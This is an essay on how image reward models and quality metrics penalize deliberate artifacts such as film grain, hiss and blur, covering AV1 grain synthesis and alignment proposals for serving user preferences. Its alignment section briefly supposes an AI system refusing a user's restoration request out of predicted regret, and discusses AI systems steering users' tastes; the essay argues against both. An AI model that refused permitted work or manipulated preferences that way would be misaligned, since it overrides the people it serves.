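In about 62% of pairs, HPSv3 gave the lower score to the picture that better fit the prompt. One prompt asked for a badly lit, noisy picture. The picture with those features scored 0.17, and the clean one scored 11.56.

BLIP and CLIP only measure how well an image matches a text, and developers built several of the reward models from them. The BLIP and CLIP results suggest that the prompts were not too hard for models of this kind. However, the odd-looking picture was usually the right answer, so a model that favored ugly pictures would also have done well on the test. Scoring the same pairs against the original captions would expose such a model.

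Some of HPSv3's bias may come from how its developers collected their data. Guo and colleagues report that raters had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists before they could take part. The developers then trained only on pairs for which confidence in the raters' verdict exceeded 95%. This removes many of the pairs that divide opinion, where an unusual taste would show up.

### Deliberate blur, old paintings and attractive faces

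Guo and colleagues then collected 2,928 photographs taken by people, from a dataset labeled for features such as motion blur and image grain. They treated these features as the photographers' choices. A language model described each photograph twice, once with its style and once without. An image generator then made a clean picture from the description without the style.

HPSv3 scored the photograph and the clean picture against the description that included the style. The clean picture scored 5.9 points higher on average. In the "Analog Degradation" category, the gap was 13.2 points, nearly the whole usual range. The two pictures differed in more than style, because one was a photograph and the other came from a generator. A researcher could isolate the effect of grain by scoring the same photograph with and without added grain.

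About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, which would have put them tenth of twelve on an August 2025 leaderboard of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while conventionally attractive AI images often score between 10 and 15. The paintings and the leaderboard images had different captions, so the ranking is only a rough guide. Paintings may also have been rare in HPSv3's training data, which would partly explain the low scores. Whatever the reason, a developer who trains a generator to score well on HPSv3 will push it away from pictures like these.

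Raters can also favor a feature unrelated to what they were asked to judge, as with the typicality bias in text ratings. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people rank sets of four faces. Participants were told that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Of the two real faces in each set, people tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge image quality. Faces that seemed more familiar did not rank significantly higher, so the study found no clear mere-exposure effect.

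Mannering and colleagues found the same leaning in reward models. They edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, and attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of five models trained on human preferences. They then asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and steered the result with the reward model HPSv2.1. Average attractiveness, which a separate model estimated on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. Reward models can also alter apparent race. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), steering with either of two reward models led a classifier to label more than 80% of images of Black people as white.

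### A default that suits most users

Guo and colleagues accept that these models should make sharp, pleasant pictures for users who express no other wish, since most people want such pictures and a default should suit most people. They object when the models do the same for users who ask for something else. Every rewritten prompt spelled out the unusual features, so the default doesn't justify leaving them out.

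A generator can have a conventional default and still follow unconventional requests. Nano Banana's ordinary pictures scored about as high as Flux Dev's, but Nano Banana changed its pictures far more when asked. The defense therefore also doesn't show that a developer must choose between serving the majority and serving everyone else.

Guo and colleagues argue that only low clarity, of their 12 qualities, might count as a technical flaw, and that photographers use even blur to convey motion or emotion. This is their reply to an objection the developer might also raise, that dim light and noise are faults nobody really wants. The photographs support the reply better than the 300 prompts do, because a program assembled the prompts from random faults. The prompts therefore test obedience but don't show how often real users want such pictures. A sample of artists' own requests would help to show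 how often they do.

Guo and colleagues also worry that people who keep getting polished pictures will adopt the generator's style as their own taste, which they call "reversed alignment". They did not test this, but it resembles the feedback loop described earlier for hiss.

### Taking film grain out and putting it back

Some of the video industry has made the opposite choice and worked hard to preserve an artifact, film grain. Photographic film has light-sensitive silver-halide crystals scattered through a layer called the emulsion. Exposure and development leave grains at random positions, so every frame has a different pattern. Digital cameras don't produce film grain, but filmmakers often add it afterwards to get the look of film.

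*Film Grain Synthesis for AV1 Video Codec* (Norkin and Birkbeck, 2018) describes how to keep grain in streamed video. Norkin, then at Netflix, and Birkbeck, then at Google, wanted to preserve grain because the industry considers it "part of the creative intent". A codec compresses video for transmission and rebuilds it for viewing. It saves data by predicting each frame from others and sending only the difference.

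Predicting one frame from another fails for film grain. Suppose two frames show the same blank wall, with independent grain patterns g₁ and g₂ that each have variance σ². When the codec subtracts the first frame from the second, the wall cancels out but g₂ − g₁ remains, with variance 2σ², twice that of the grain in either frame. Unless the codec uses a lot of data to encode this noise, the grain is damaged or lost.

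AV1, a codec that many streaming services use, therefore sends a description of the grain:

1. The encoder removes the grain and compresses the smooth video.
2. It subtracts the smooth video from the original and studies what is left in flat areas, because edges and textures could distort the measurement.
3. It models each grain value as a weighted sum of up to 24 neighboring values plus a random number. The weights capture how coarse the grain is.
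4. It records how the strength of the grain, f, varies with the brightness of the picture, Y.
5. The viewer's device uses this description to generate a small patch of new grain, G. It copies random pieces of the patch across the frame and changes each pixel's brightness from Y to Y + f(Y) × G.

The description of the grain takes up at most 145 bytes. Sending it with every frame, at 24 frames per second, would need about 28 kilobits per second (kbps). The method cut the total from 22,137 to 5,833 kbps in a sequence from *Breaking Bad*, and from 5,729 to 2,821 kbps in one from *Lawrence of Arabia*. Norkin and Birkbeck thought the new versions also looked better, because direct compression often removed the grain or made it pulse. Their comparison was informal and covered a few sequences with heavy grain.

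Netflix used film grain synthesis for only a few titles when it launched AV1 streaming in 2021, according to TV Technology's *Netflix Rolls Out AV1 Film Grain Synthesis Streams for Film Content*. Netflix announced a wider rollout in July 2025. IBC quotes a Netflix blog post that credits the method with "significant bitrate reduction". Earlier codecs often required a choice between keeping grain and saving data, but this method allows both. The wider rollout is therefore weak evidence of how much Netflix would give up to preserve grain.

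It also doesn't depend on whether viewers like grain. Netflix can deliver the film as the director made it without knowing whether the director chose grain out of habit. But Netflix has to rely on the viewer's device to put the grain back. Older codecs made this step optional and many devices left it out, so Norkin and Birkbeck proposed making it compulsory in AV1.

The viewer sees new grain with roughly the same statistics as the old. That should satisfy someone who likes the texture, but not someone who wants to see the marks on the actual negative, much as some of MoFi's customers wanted an unbroken analog chain. The process can also lose detail if the encoder removes part of the picture as grain, and the viewer's device cannot restore it. The 8K Association notes that AV1's grain synthesis has critics.

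### Why good grain gets a bad score

Norkin and Birkbeck judged their results by eye because they expected objective quality measures to "not work well". A common measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), shows the problem. It compares two images pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² / E)

where M is the largest possible pixel value and E is the average squared error. Higher is better. Suppose the original has grain with variance σ² and the codec reproduces everything else perfectly. If the codec leaves the grain out, E is σ². If it adds new grain with exactly the right texture and strength, E is 2σ², because the new specks fall in different places from the old ones. Doubling E lowers the PSNR by about 3 decibels (dB), so the smooth video gets the better score even though the grainy one looks more like the original.

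In *Deep Analog*, Mu (2026) measured a similar effect in a program that gives digital photographs the look of film. The program matches the colors of a single film frame that the user supplies, then adds grain and halation, the soft glow that film produces around bright areas. Mu scored each stage on 350 pairs of images using PSNR and LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people (lower is better).

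| Stage | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| No processing | 21.19 | 0.517 |
| Color | 22.05 | 0.308 |
| Color and grain | 21.82 | 0.415 |
| Color, grain and halation | 21.76 | 0.416 |

Matching the colors improved both scores. Adding grain then made both worse and undid about half of the improvement in LPIPS. Mu explains that the LPIPS network had not been trained to distinguish film grain from unwanted noise. But the target images had no added grain, so even a perfect measure of difference would have counted grain as an error. The scores measure how close each result came to a clean photograph, which the program was not meant to produce.

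Mu therefore asked four imaging professionals to pick the real film photograph from each of 16 pairs, where the other photograph was an imitation. They were right in 38 of 64 trials, or 59%, where guessing would give 50%. With so few trials, their true success rate could plausibly be from about 47% to 71%, and one of the four sat on Mu's thesis committee. The test also measured only whether the imitation could pass for film. Someone who mistook the imitation for film could still prefer the photograph without grain.

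### Separating damage from detail in old films

Restorers have to deal with grain, scratches and dust in the same frame, usually without an undamaged copy from which a network could learn what to remove. Developers therefore take clean modern video, damage it artificially, and train the network to undo the damage. Jastrzębski, Glinkowski and colleagues (2026), in *AbsoluteDegradation*, tried to make this damage more realistic. Their simulated scratches last for several frames, the picture drifts as if the film were moving unevenly through a projector, and the strength of the grain depends on brightness.

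They trained six restoration networks twice, once with this method and once with an older one, then ran them on footage from 30 films made between 1896 and 1918. In a blinded test, 93 people saw two restorations of the same clip by the same network, one from each training method. Asked to pick the better one, they chose the new method's version in 64.7% of 1,395 trials. The share ranged from 89.9% for one network to 54.2% for another, which was too close to an even split to be conclusive.

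The new method made the results of a network called RVRT worse on all four automatic measures of single-frame quality, yet people chose those results 59.8% of the time. Jastrzębski and colleagues also found that one of the measures, BRISQUE, tends to give better scores to overly smoothed images. When they trained another network with simple random noise in place of the more realistic grain, BRISQUE improved while the other three measures got worse. They say that training with the simpler noise had led the network to flatten fine texture in the film.

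The training targets were clean digital clips, so the networks learned to remove grain, among other things. More realistic grain may have helped them distinguish it from fine detail in the scene, but it did not teach them to preserve the look of film.

Participants in the human test were not asked about that look either. Their instructions were to consider sharpness, glitches, smooth motion and whether the clip looked like "a natural, high-quality video". The damaged original played above the two restorations, but people could not choose it, so the results show which restoration they preferred, not whether they wanted the film restored.

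### The information a quality score needs

Suppose a viewer's device can show a film with newly synthesized grain or with none. Which version scores higher depends on the comparison:

| What the score compares | Version that scores higher |
|---|---|
| Each version with a clean target | Smooth |
| Each version with the grainy original, pixel by pixel | Smooth |
| The strength and coarseness of the grain with those of the original | Grainy |

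The last comparison suits a streaming service that wants to deliver a film as its director made it. It would be a poor choice for a video call from a dark room, where the camera adds noise that nobody intended. Viewers may not be able to tell the two cases apart from the picture alone. Norkin and Birkbeck note that camera noise can look much like film grain after scaling and compression. Anyone scoring the picture therefore needs to know where the noise came from, for example from a record of the camera, the editing and any later copying.

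Mannering and colleagues suggest that a reward score should depend on a face's attractiveness only when the prompt mentions attractiveness. They estimated how attractiveness affected reward scores and adjusted the scores to reduce that effect. For HPSv3 and faces from one generator, the correlation between attractiveness and the score fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

The same correction would not be enough for grain, because a score that ignored grain would also ignore noise that ruins a picture. A better score would include the amount of grain that someone wants:

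score = q − c(g − t)²

where q is the quality of everything else, g is the amount of grain in the picture, t is the amount wanted, and c is how much a mismatch matters. A score that always favors smooth pictures in effect sets t to zero for everyone. If a director chose a grain level of 4, then t is 4, and removing all the grain costs as much as doubling it. For the video call, t could stay at zero.

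A developer could take t from the user's request or from a record of what the filmmaker chose, and use the majority's taste only when neither exists. This would prevent the errors Guo and colleagues found in response to explicit requests. But t records only how much grain someone wants, not whether they would still want that much after reflection.

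## Rules for what an AI system should preserve

A score can base the right amount of grain on a user's request or a filmmaker's records, but people must still decide which requests should count and what to do when there are none. Researchers have proposed four broad rules. A system could serve people's preferences as they are, serve the preferences people would have if they knew more, follow norms suited to its role, or limit how it changes people's preferences over time.

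Three invented requests help to compare these rules:

- The woman with her grandfather's cassette asks a system to remove the hiss from another of his tapes. The system has a record of her going back to the hissy original after earlier restorations.
- A publisher wants a new memoir to look like a book from 1890, with worn letters and uneven ink.
- A television company asks which frame rate its sets should use for films by default, in ten million homes.

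### Serving preferences as they are

The simplest rule is to do what people ask or, if they haven't asked, what their past choices suggest they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the views behind this rule *preferentist*. On these views, a system aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences as far as it can, while one aligned with many people does the same for some combined total of their preferences.

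OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a political argument for something close to this. OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions from the company, developers and users, in a set order of priority, rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own. If it trained them to obey only the instructions that fit its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions at a very broad level. A company surely has even less standing to tell a family how its tapes should sound. The woman may also notice something the system doesn't, such as damage to the voice.

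But this rule also preserves accidents, such as the missing treble in 1940s radios. It's also unclear which preference to serve when two conflict. The woman has asked for a clean file, but her history suggests she will go back to the hiss. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think nobody has explained what alignment with a person's preferences means once those preferences change or differ between contexts. They would reserve reward learning for narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade off their values on a single scale. Removing a click from a recording may be such a task, but deciding how a family's recordings should sound probably isn't.

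The television company's viewers have made no request, so the company would have to hold a vote. The result could depend on the clips and screens it used, as the earlier frame-rate experiments suggest.

### Serving what people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed acting on people's better-informed wishes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his simplest example, a person wants a diamond that is in box B but asks for box A because they guess wrongly. In a sense, they want box B. Yudkowsky extended this idea to humanity. An AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes largely agreed. He had in mind a future AI far more capable than people, so applying the idea to a tape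 restorer is only a modest test of it.

Extrapolation handles mistaken beliefs well. For instance, an audiophile who wants all-analog records only because of a false belief about digital sound would stop wanting them once he learned the truth.

The obvious danger is paternalism. A system that predicts the woman will want the hiss back might refuse to remove it. Even if the prediction is right, the refusal could be wrong, because she may want the clean file for her brother, who hears poorly. Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem. He wanted a system guided by people's extrapolated wishes to be able to stop a regrettable act fairly easily, but to need much stronger agreement among those wishes before imposing something people didn't understand. Here, the system could refuse to erase the original tape but would still make the copy she asked for.

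Indeterminacy is harder to fix. To apply Yudkowsky's condition that people have "grown up farther together", the television company would have to decide what frame rate they grew up watching. The preferences of Kirk's students shifted toward whichever range of sound they had been hearing, so extrapolating the same student through two listening histories could give two different answers. The philosopher David Sobel raised a general version of this difficulty in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare every life open to them, people would need to know what living each one is like, but having lived one life can change how they respond to another.

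Someone could extrapolate people's wishes through many possible histories and keep only the wishes that appear in all of them. This might support keeping original recordings, since people with different tastes can all want the option of going back to them. It might give no answer on frame rates. In Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI that finds no agreement should not act, but a television manufacturer has to choose some default setting.

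### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles. A system with one task would follow the standards of that task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected should negotiate these standards. Different systems could follow different values, so an archive's restoration software could preserve hiss while a telephone app removed it.

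One advantage is that developers can ask clearer questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current methods confuse people's judgments about a particular norm with their overall preferences. A listener might enjoy the clean version of a tape more but still think an archive should keep the noisy one. If a developer asks only which version is better, the answer could reflect either opinion. The developer would record both by asking separately which version is more pleasant and which one an archive should keep.

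Roles also involve duties to people whom a client's preferences leave out. The publisher is paying for the memoir, but a typesetter normally has some responsibility to readers too. A good typesetter might accept worn letters on the title page but object to them in 300 pages of text. The experiments on typefaces partly support the publisher, since readers coped quite well with unusual letters even when they disliked them. But worn type and uneven ink may cause different problems, and a reader with poor eyesight might struggle more than those volunteers did.

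Norms are also shaped by historical accident. A system that learned its role from the trade printers who avoided denting the paper would refuse to make the dents that letterpress clients now request. Cinematographers developed their craft around 24 fps, so a system trained on their standards would inherit that frame rate too.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that people can renegotiate an outdated norm. They favor agreements that people with different values could accept, rather than a simple total of preferences. But someone has to decide who takes part. A meeting of directors, television manufacturers and today's viewers might choose 24 fps because they all grew up with it. The setting will most affect the tastes of viewers who are young children or not yet born, so somebody would have to represent them without knowing what they will like.

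### Governing how preferences develop

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) assume that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, and they think designers should govern that influence because preventing it altogether isn't realistic. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. For example, the woman may want to hear a clear voice tonight, hope to make a copy her brother can follow, see herself as the keeper of the family's recordings, and care about her family.

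Their model builds on the changing-reward approach of Carroll and colleagues. It includes the state of the world, the person's preferences and the person's beliefs, all of which can change in response to the system's actions and how those actions are presented. With a restoration tool, removing hiss is an action, while labeling the clean file "improved" and playing it first are presentation, which can also change what she comes to like.

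The system then tries to improve the person's well-being within five limits:

| Limit | What it requires | Applied to the tape |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Avoid lasting conflict between layers of preference | Find a way to provide a clear voice and preserve the family's recording |
| Reflective endorsement | Avoid results the person would reject looking back | Check whether she is still content with the restoration months later |
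| Bounded influence | Limit how far preferences move from a baseline | Don't steadily train her to dislike hiss |
| Epistemic integrity | Don't increase factual errors that shape preferences | Tell her that the software altered the file |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Protect future options when preferences are uncertain | Keep the original and let her switch back |

The limits work better together than alone. Suppose the woman's immediate wants would lead her to choose the clean version 90% of the time, while her commitment to the family's recordings would lead her to choose it 10% of the time. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the measures of conflict Kanwal and Tran suggest, would be 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Providing both versions would remove the need to choose. Persuading her that the recordings don't matter would also end the conflict, and if both percentages became 90,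 the divergence would fall to zero. The limit on conflict would allow either solution, so another limit has to exclude the persuasion.

Reflective endorsement might not exclude it, because Kanwal and Tran judge the result by the person's preferences at the end of the period. In the earlier frame-rate example, viewers accustomed to either rate could look back and approve of what the service had shown them.

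Bounded influence is meant for this problem. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences expected at time t with the system and those expected under a baseline. The limits are

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

where B is a budget for total influence and δ is the most allowed at any one time. Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control the speed of change, but as written it controls distance. A preference that moves by δ overnight passes, just like one that takes five years to move that far. The first limit is strange for lasting changes. If a service shifts a viewer's favorite frame rate by 0.1 of a doubling and the shift lasts, it adds 0.1 to the total every week. With B at 5, the service exhausts its budget in 50 weeks, however much the viewer likes the result.

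A designer could repair this by limiting movement from one week to the next and counting a lasting shift once. Kanwal and Tran present their formalism as a sketch and leave the measures and limits open. They also let the baseline depend on context. In education, for example, they suggest comparing a system with a human tutor instead of no intervention. The television company could compare its sets with a cinema or its competitors' sets, and a default of 60 fps might count as a large influence under one comparison and almost none under the other.

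Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that alignment is underdetermined until people decide which changes in preference count as improvements. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when existing preferences come from something like addiction or discrimination. Preferences about hiss and frame rates seldom involve such harm, so the baseline seems a reasonable starting point there, though it gives no reason to think that today's tastes are the best ones.

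### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Both companies publish guidance that combines parts of these proposals. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses it in training and gives it final authority over its other guidance, but warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

In the January 2026 text, Anthropic wants Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider people's underlying goals and unstated standards. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview while caring about their long-term well-being. When someone comes to rely on Claude, it matters whether they would, on reflection, endorse that reliance. Anthropic also forbids manipulation that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reasoning, and wants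 Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. The concern about diversity applies much more to a setting for ten million televisions than to one woman's tape.

OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists its core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation.

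*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI wants its GPT models to consider how users might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. For example, GPT can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat this prediction as "a decision the user has already made".

This answers the charge of paternalism well, because the system uses extrapolation to decide what to ask and leaves the decision to the user. The woman would tire of answering the same question for forty tapes, so the system would also need to remember her answer. Under the new Spec, as Mowshowitz describes it, GPT should use a person's history without overgeneralizing from it or overriding the details of the current request. For the tape, this suggests making the clean file as requested, keeping the original, and mentioning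 that she went back to the originals before.

In an earlier version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) committed to preventing uses of its models that manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the Spec's "red line" principles have not changed. In *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules and wants its models to follow users' style preferences more. Cornelißen also notes OpenAI's warning that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

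Neither OpenAI's five values nor Anthropic's principles on helpfulness, autonomy and manipulation include a rule about technical artifacts, so anyone applying them to hiss or grain has to interpret them. Mowshowitz criticizes many of OpenAI's new examples for having obvious answers, which gives a model little help with hard cases. A request that conflicts with the person's past behavior would be a more useful example than an angry email.

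The companies also haven't settled who should set the norms. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users give instructions. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude to read and favored precision over accessibility. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects to the assumption that the public would not want the details and argues that Anthropic could have written a public version. A more readable document would help people criticize the rules, but it would still be far from the negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want.

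### How the rules handle the three requests

The table shows the most natural reading of each rule. A determined defender could probably argue for a different answer in several places.

| Rule | Grandfather's tape | Memoir from "1890" | Default frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve preferences as they are | Remove the hiss, as she asked | Follow the publisher's design | Use the rate that wins a vote of today's viewers |
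| Serve better-informed preferences | Predict whether she will want the hiss back | Predict whether the publisher would keep the design after watching people read it | No clear answer if it depends on what viewers grew up with |
| Follow the norms of a role | Make the copy, preserve the source and record the changes | Follow the design but keep the text readable | Show each film at the rate its makers chose |
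| Govern changes in preferences | Provide both versions and avoid steering her | Allow the old look but don't mislead readers about the book's age | Change tastes only slowly and openly, from a baseline someone has to choose |

The rules agree most about the tape. All of them allow a clean copy alongside an untouched original, which takes only a little storage. They would conflict if she asked the system to erase the original. Serving her request means deleting it, while a restorer's norms and the limit that protects future options both count against deletion. OpenAI's approach would be to warn her, then respect her decision. That seems right if the tape is hers alone, but less clear if her brother has a claim to it.

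The memoir's worn letters can be honest decoration if the copyright page shows a modern date, because a reader who sees it knows the book is new. If the publisher leaves the date out so that buyers take the book for an antique, the letters become part of a deception, much as MoFi's labels did. The rule of serving the publisher's preferences gives an AI system no reason to refuse, but the other rules do, because they consider what buyers would think if they knew, what a printer owes them, or what the design leads them to believe. The publisher could also offer an e-book in plain type for readers who find the old style difficult, and keep the old style for everyone else.

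The rules differ most over the television. A strong advantage of following each film's own frame rate is that a director can shoot one film at 24 fps and the next at 48 without the manufacturer overruling either choice. But a manufacturer also has norms, such as making a picture that customers like in the shop, and those might favor artificial smoothing. People can therefore use role-based norms to decide only after they agree whether a television should behave more like a projector or like a product that improves what it plays.

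### When a default shapes later tastes

If the woman keeps the hiss, her choice mostly affects her own family, and she can compare both versions and change her mind. Viewers of a new television didn't ask for its frame rate, and many may never look for the setting that changes it, just as few Harvard employees changed their health plans. Children in those homes may then learn from the default what a film should look like.

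Evidence that digital systems influence people goes well beyond film, although it varies in strength. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the posts people saw altered the emotions they expressed. In that experiment, run by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), showing fewer positive posts reduced positive words in people's updates by only about a tenth of a percentage point. They measured a week of posting, so the result shows that a feed can influence expression but provides little evidence about lasting tastes.

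A second Facebook study bears more directly on habit. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those people reported somewhat greater well-being, and after the payments ended they used Facebook less than the control group did and valued it less. A record of their earlier use would therefore have overstated how much they would want Facebook after a month away.

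Language models can influence opinions in a single session. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favored one side. The assistant shifted what they wrote toward that side, and their answers to a survey shifted the same way. The survey came soon after the writing, so the change in opinion may not have lasted.

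To complete a feedback loop, people's changed opinions must also influence later models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for such a loop in simulations and in records of real conversations with GPT models. They found that the conversations became less diverse after new model versions were released, and stayed that way. This fits the hypothesis, but new versions can also attract different users or encourage different tasks, which could explain the drop. Randomly assigning models to users would give stronger evidence. Kanwal and Tran cite similar concerns about variety, including research in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the group's work less diverse.

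A simple model shows how a default could preserve itself. Suppose the television company polls its viewers every year and makes the more popular frame rate the default. Each year, new viewers replace 5% of the audience. Of the newcomers, 70% come to prefer whichever rate is the default, and nobody changes their mind later.

| Viewers who prefer 24 fps at the start | Default the company sets | Prefer 24 fps after 20 years | Prefer 24 fps in the long run |
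|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 24 fps | 65% | 70% |
| 45% | 48 fps | 35% | 30% |

A ten-point difference grows to about 30 points after 20 years and 40 in the long run. In both cases every poll supports the existing default, so the company would always think it was giving people what they wanted. The original difference could have come from an unusual choice of clips. The 70% figure is invented, and there would be no feedback loop if newcomers ignored the default.

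Viewers' later approval is thus poor evidence for the default that helped produce it, whether that default keeps 24 fps or replaces it. This also gives the company a reason to meet a higher standard than the woman does. Kanwal and Tran argue that the requirements on a system should increase with its influence, and a lasting default in ten million homes has far more influence than one restored tape.

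The company could measure how much its default influences viewers' approval. It could ship a small, randomly chosen share of new sets with the other default, tell buyers about the trial, and make the setting easy to find and change. If each group mostly came to prefer its own default, the default would be shaping their taste, whereas if both groups preferred the same rate, that would suggest the preference had to do with the rate itself. The company would have to run the trial while films at both rates were still common, because viewers who see 24 fps everywhere else would bring that habit to either set.
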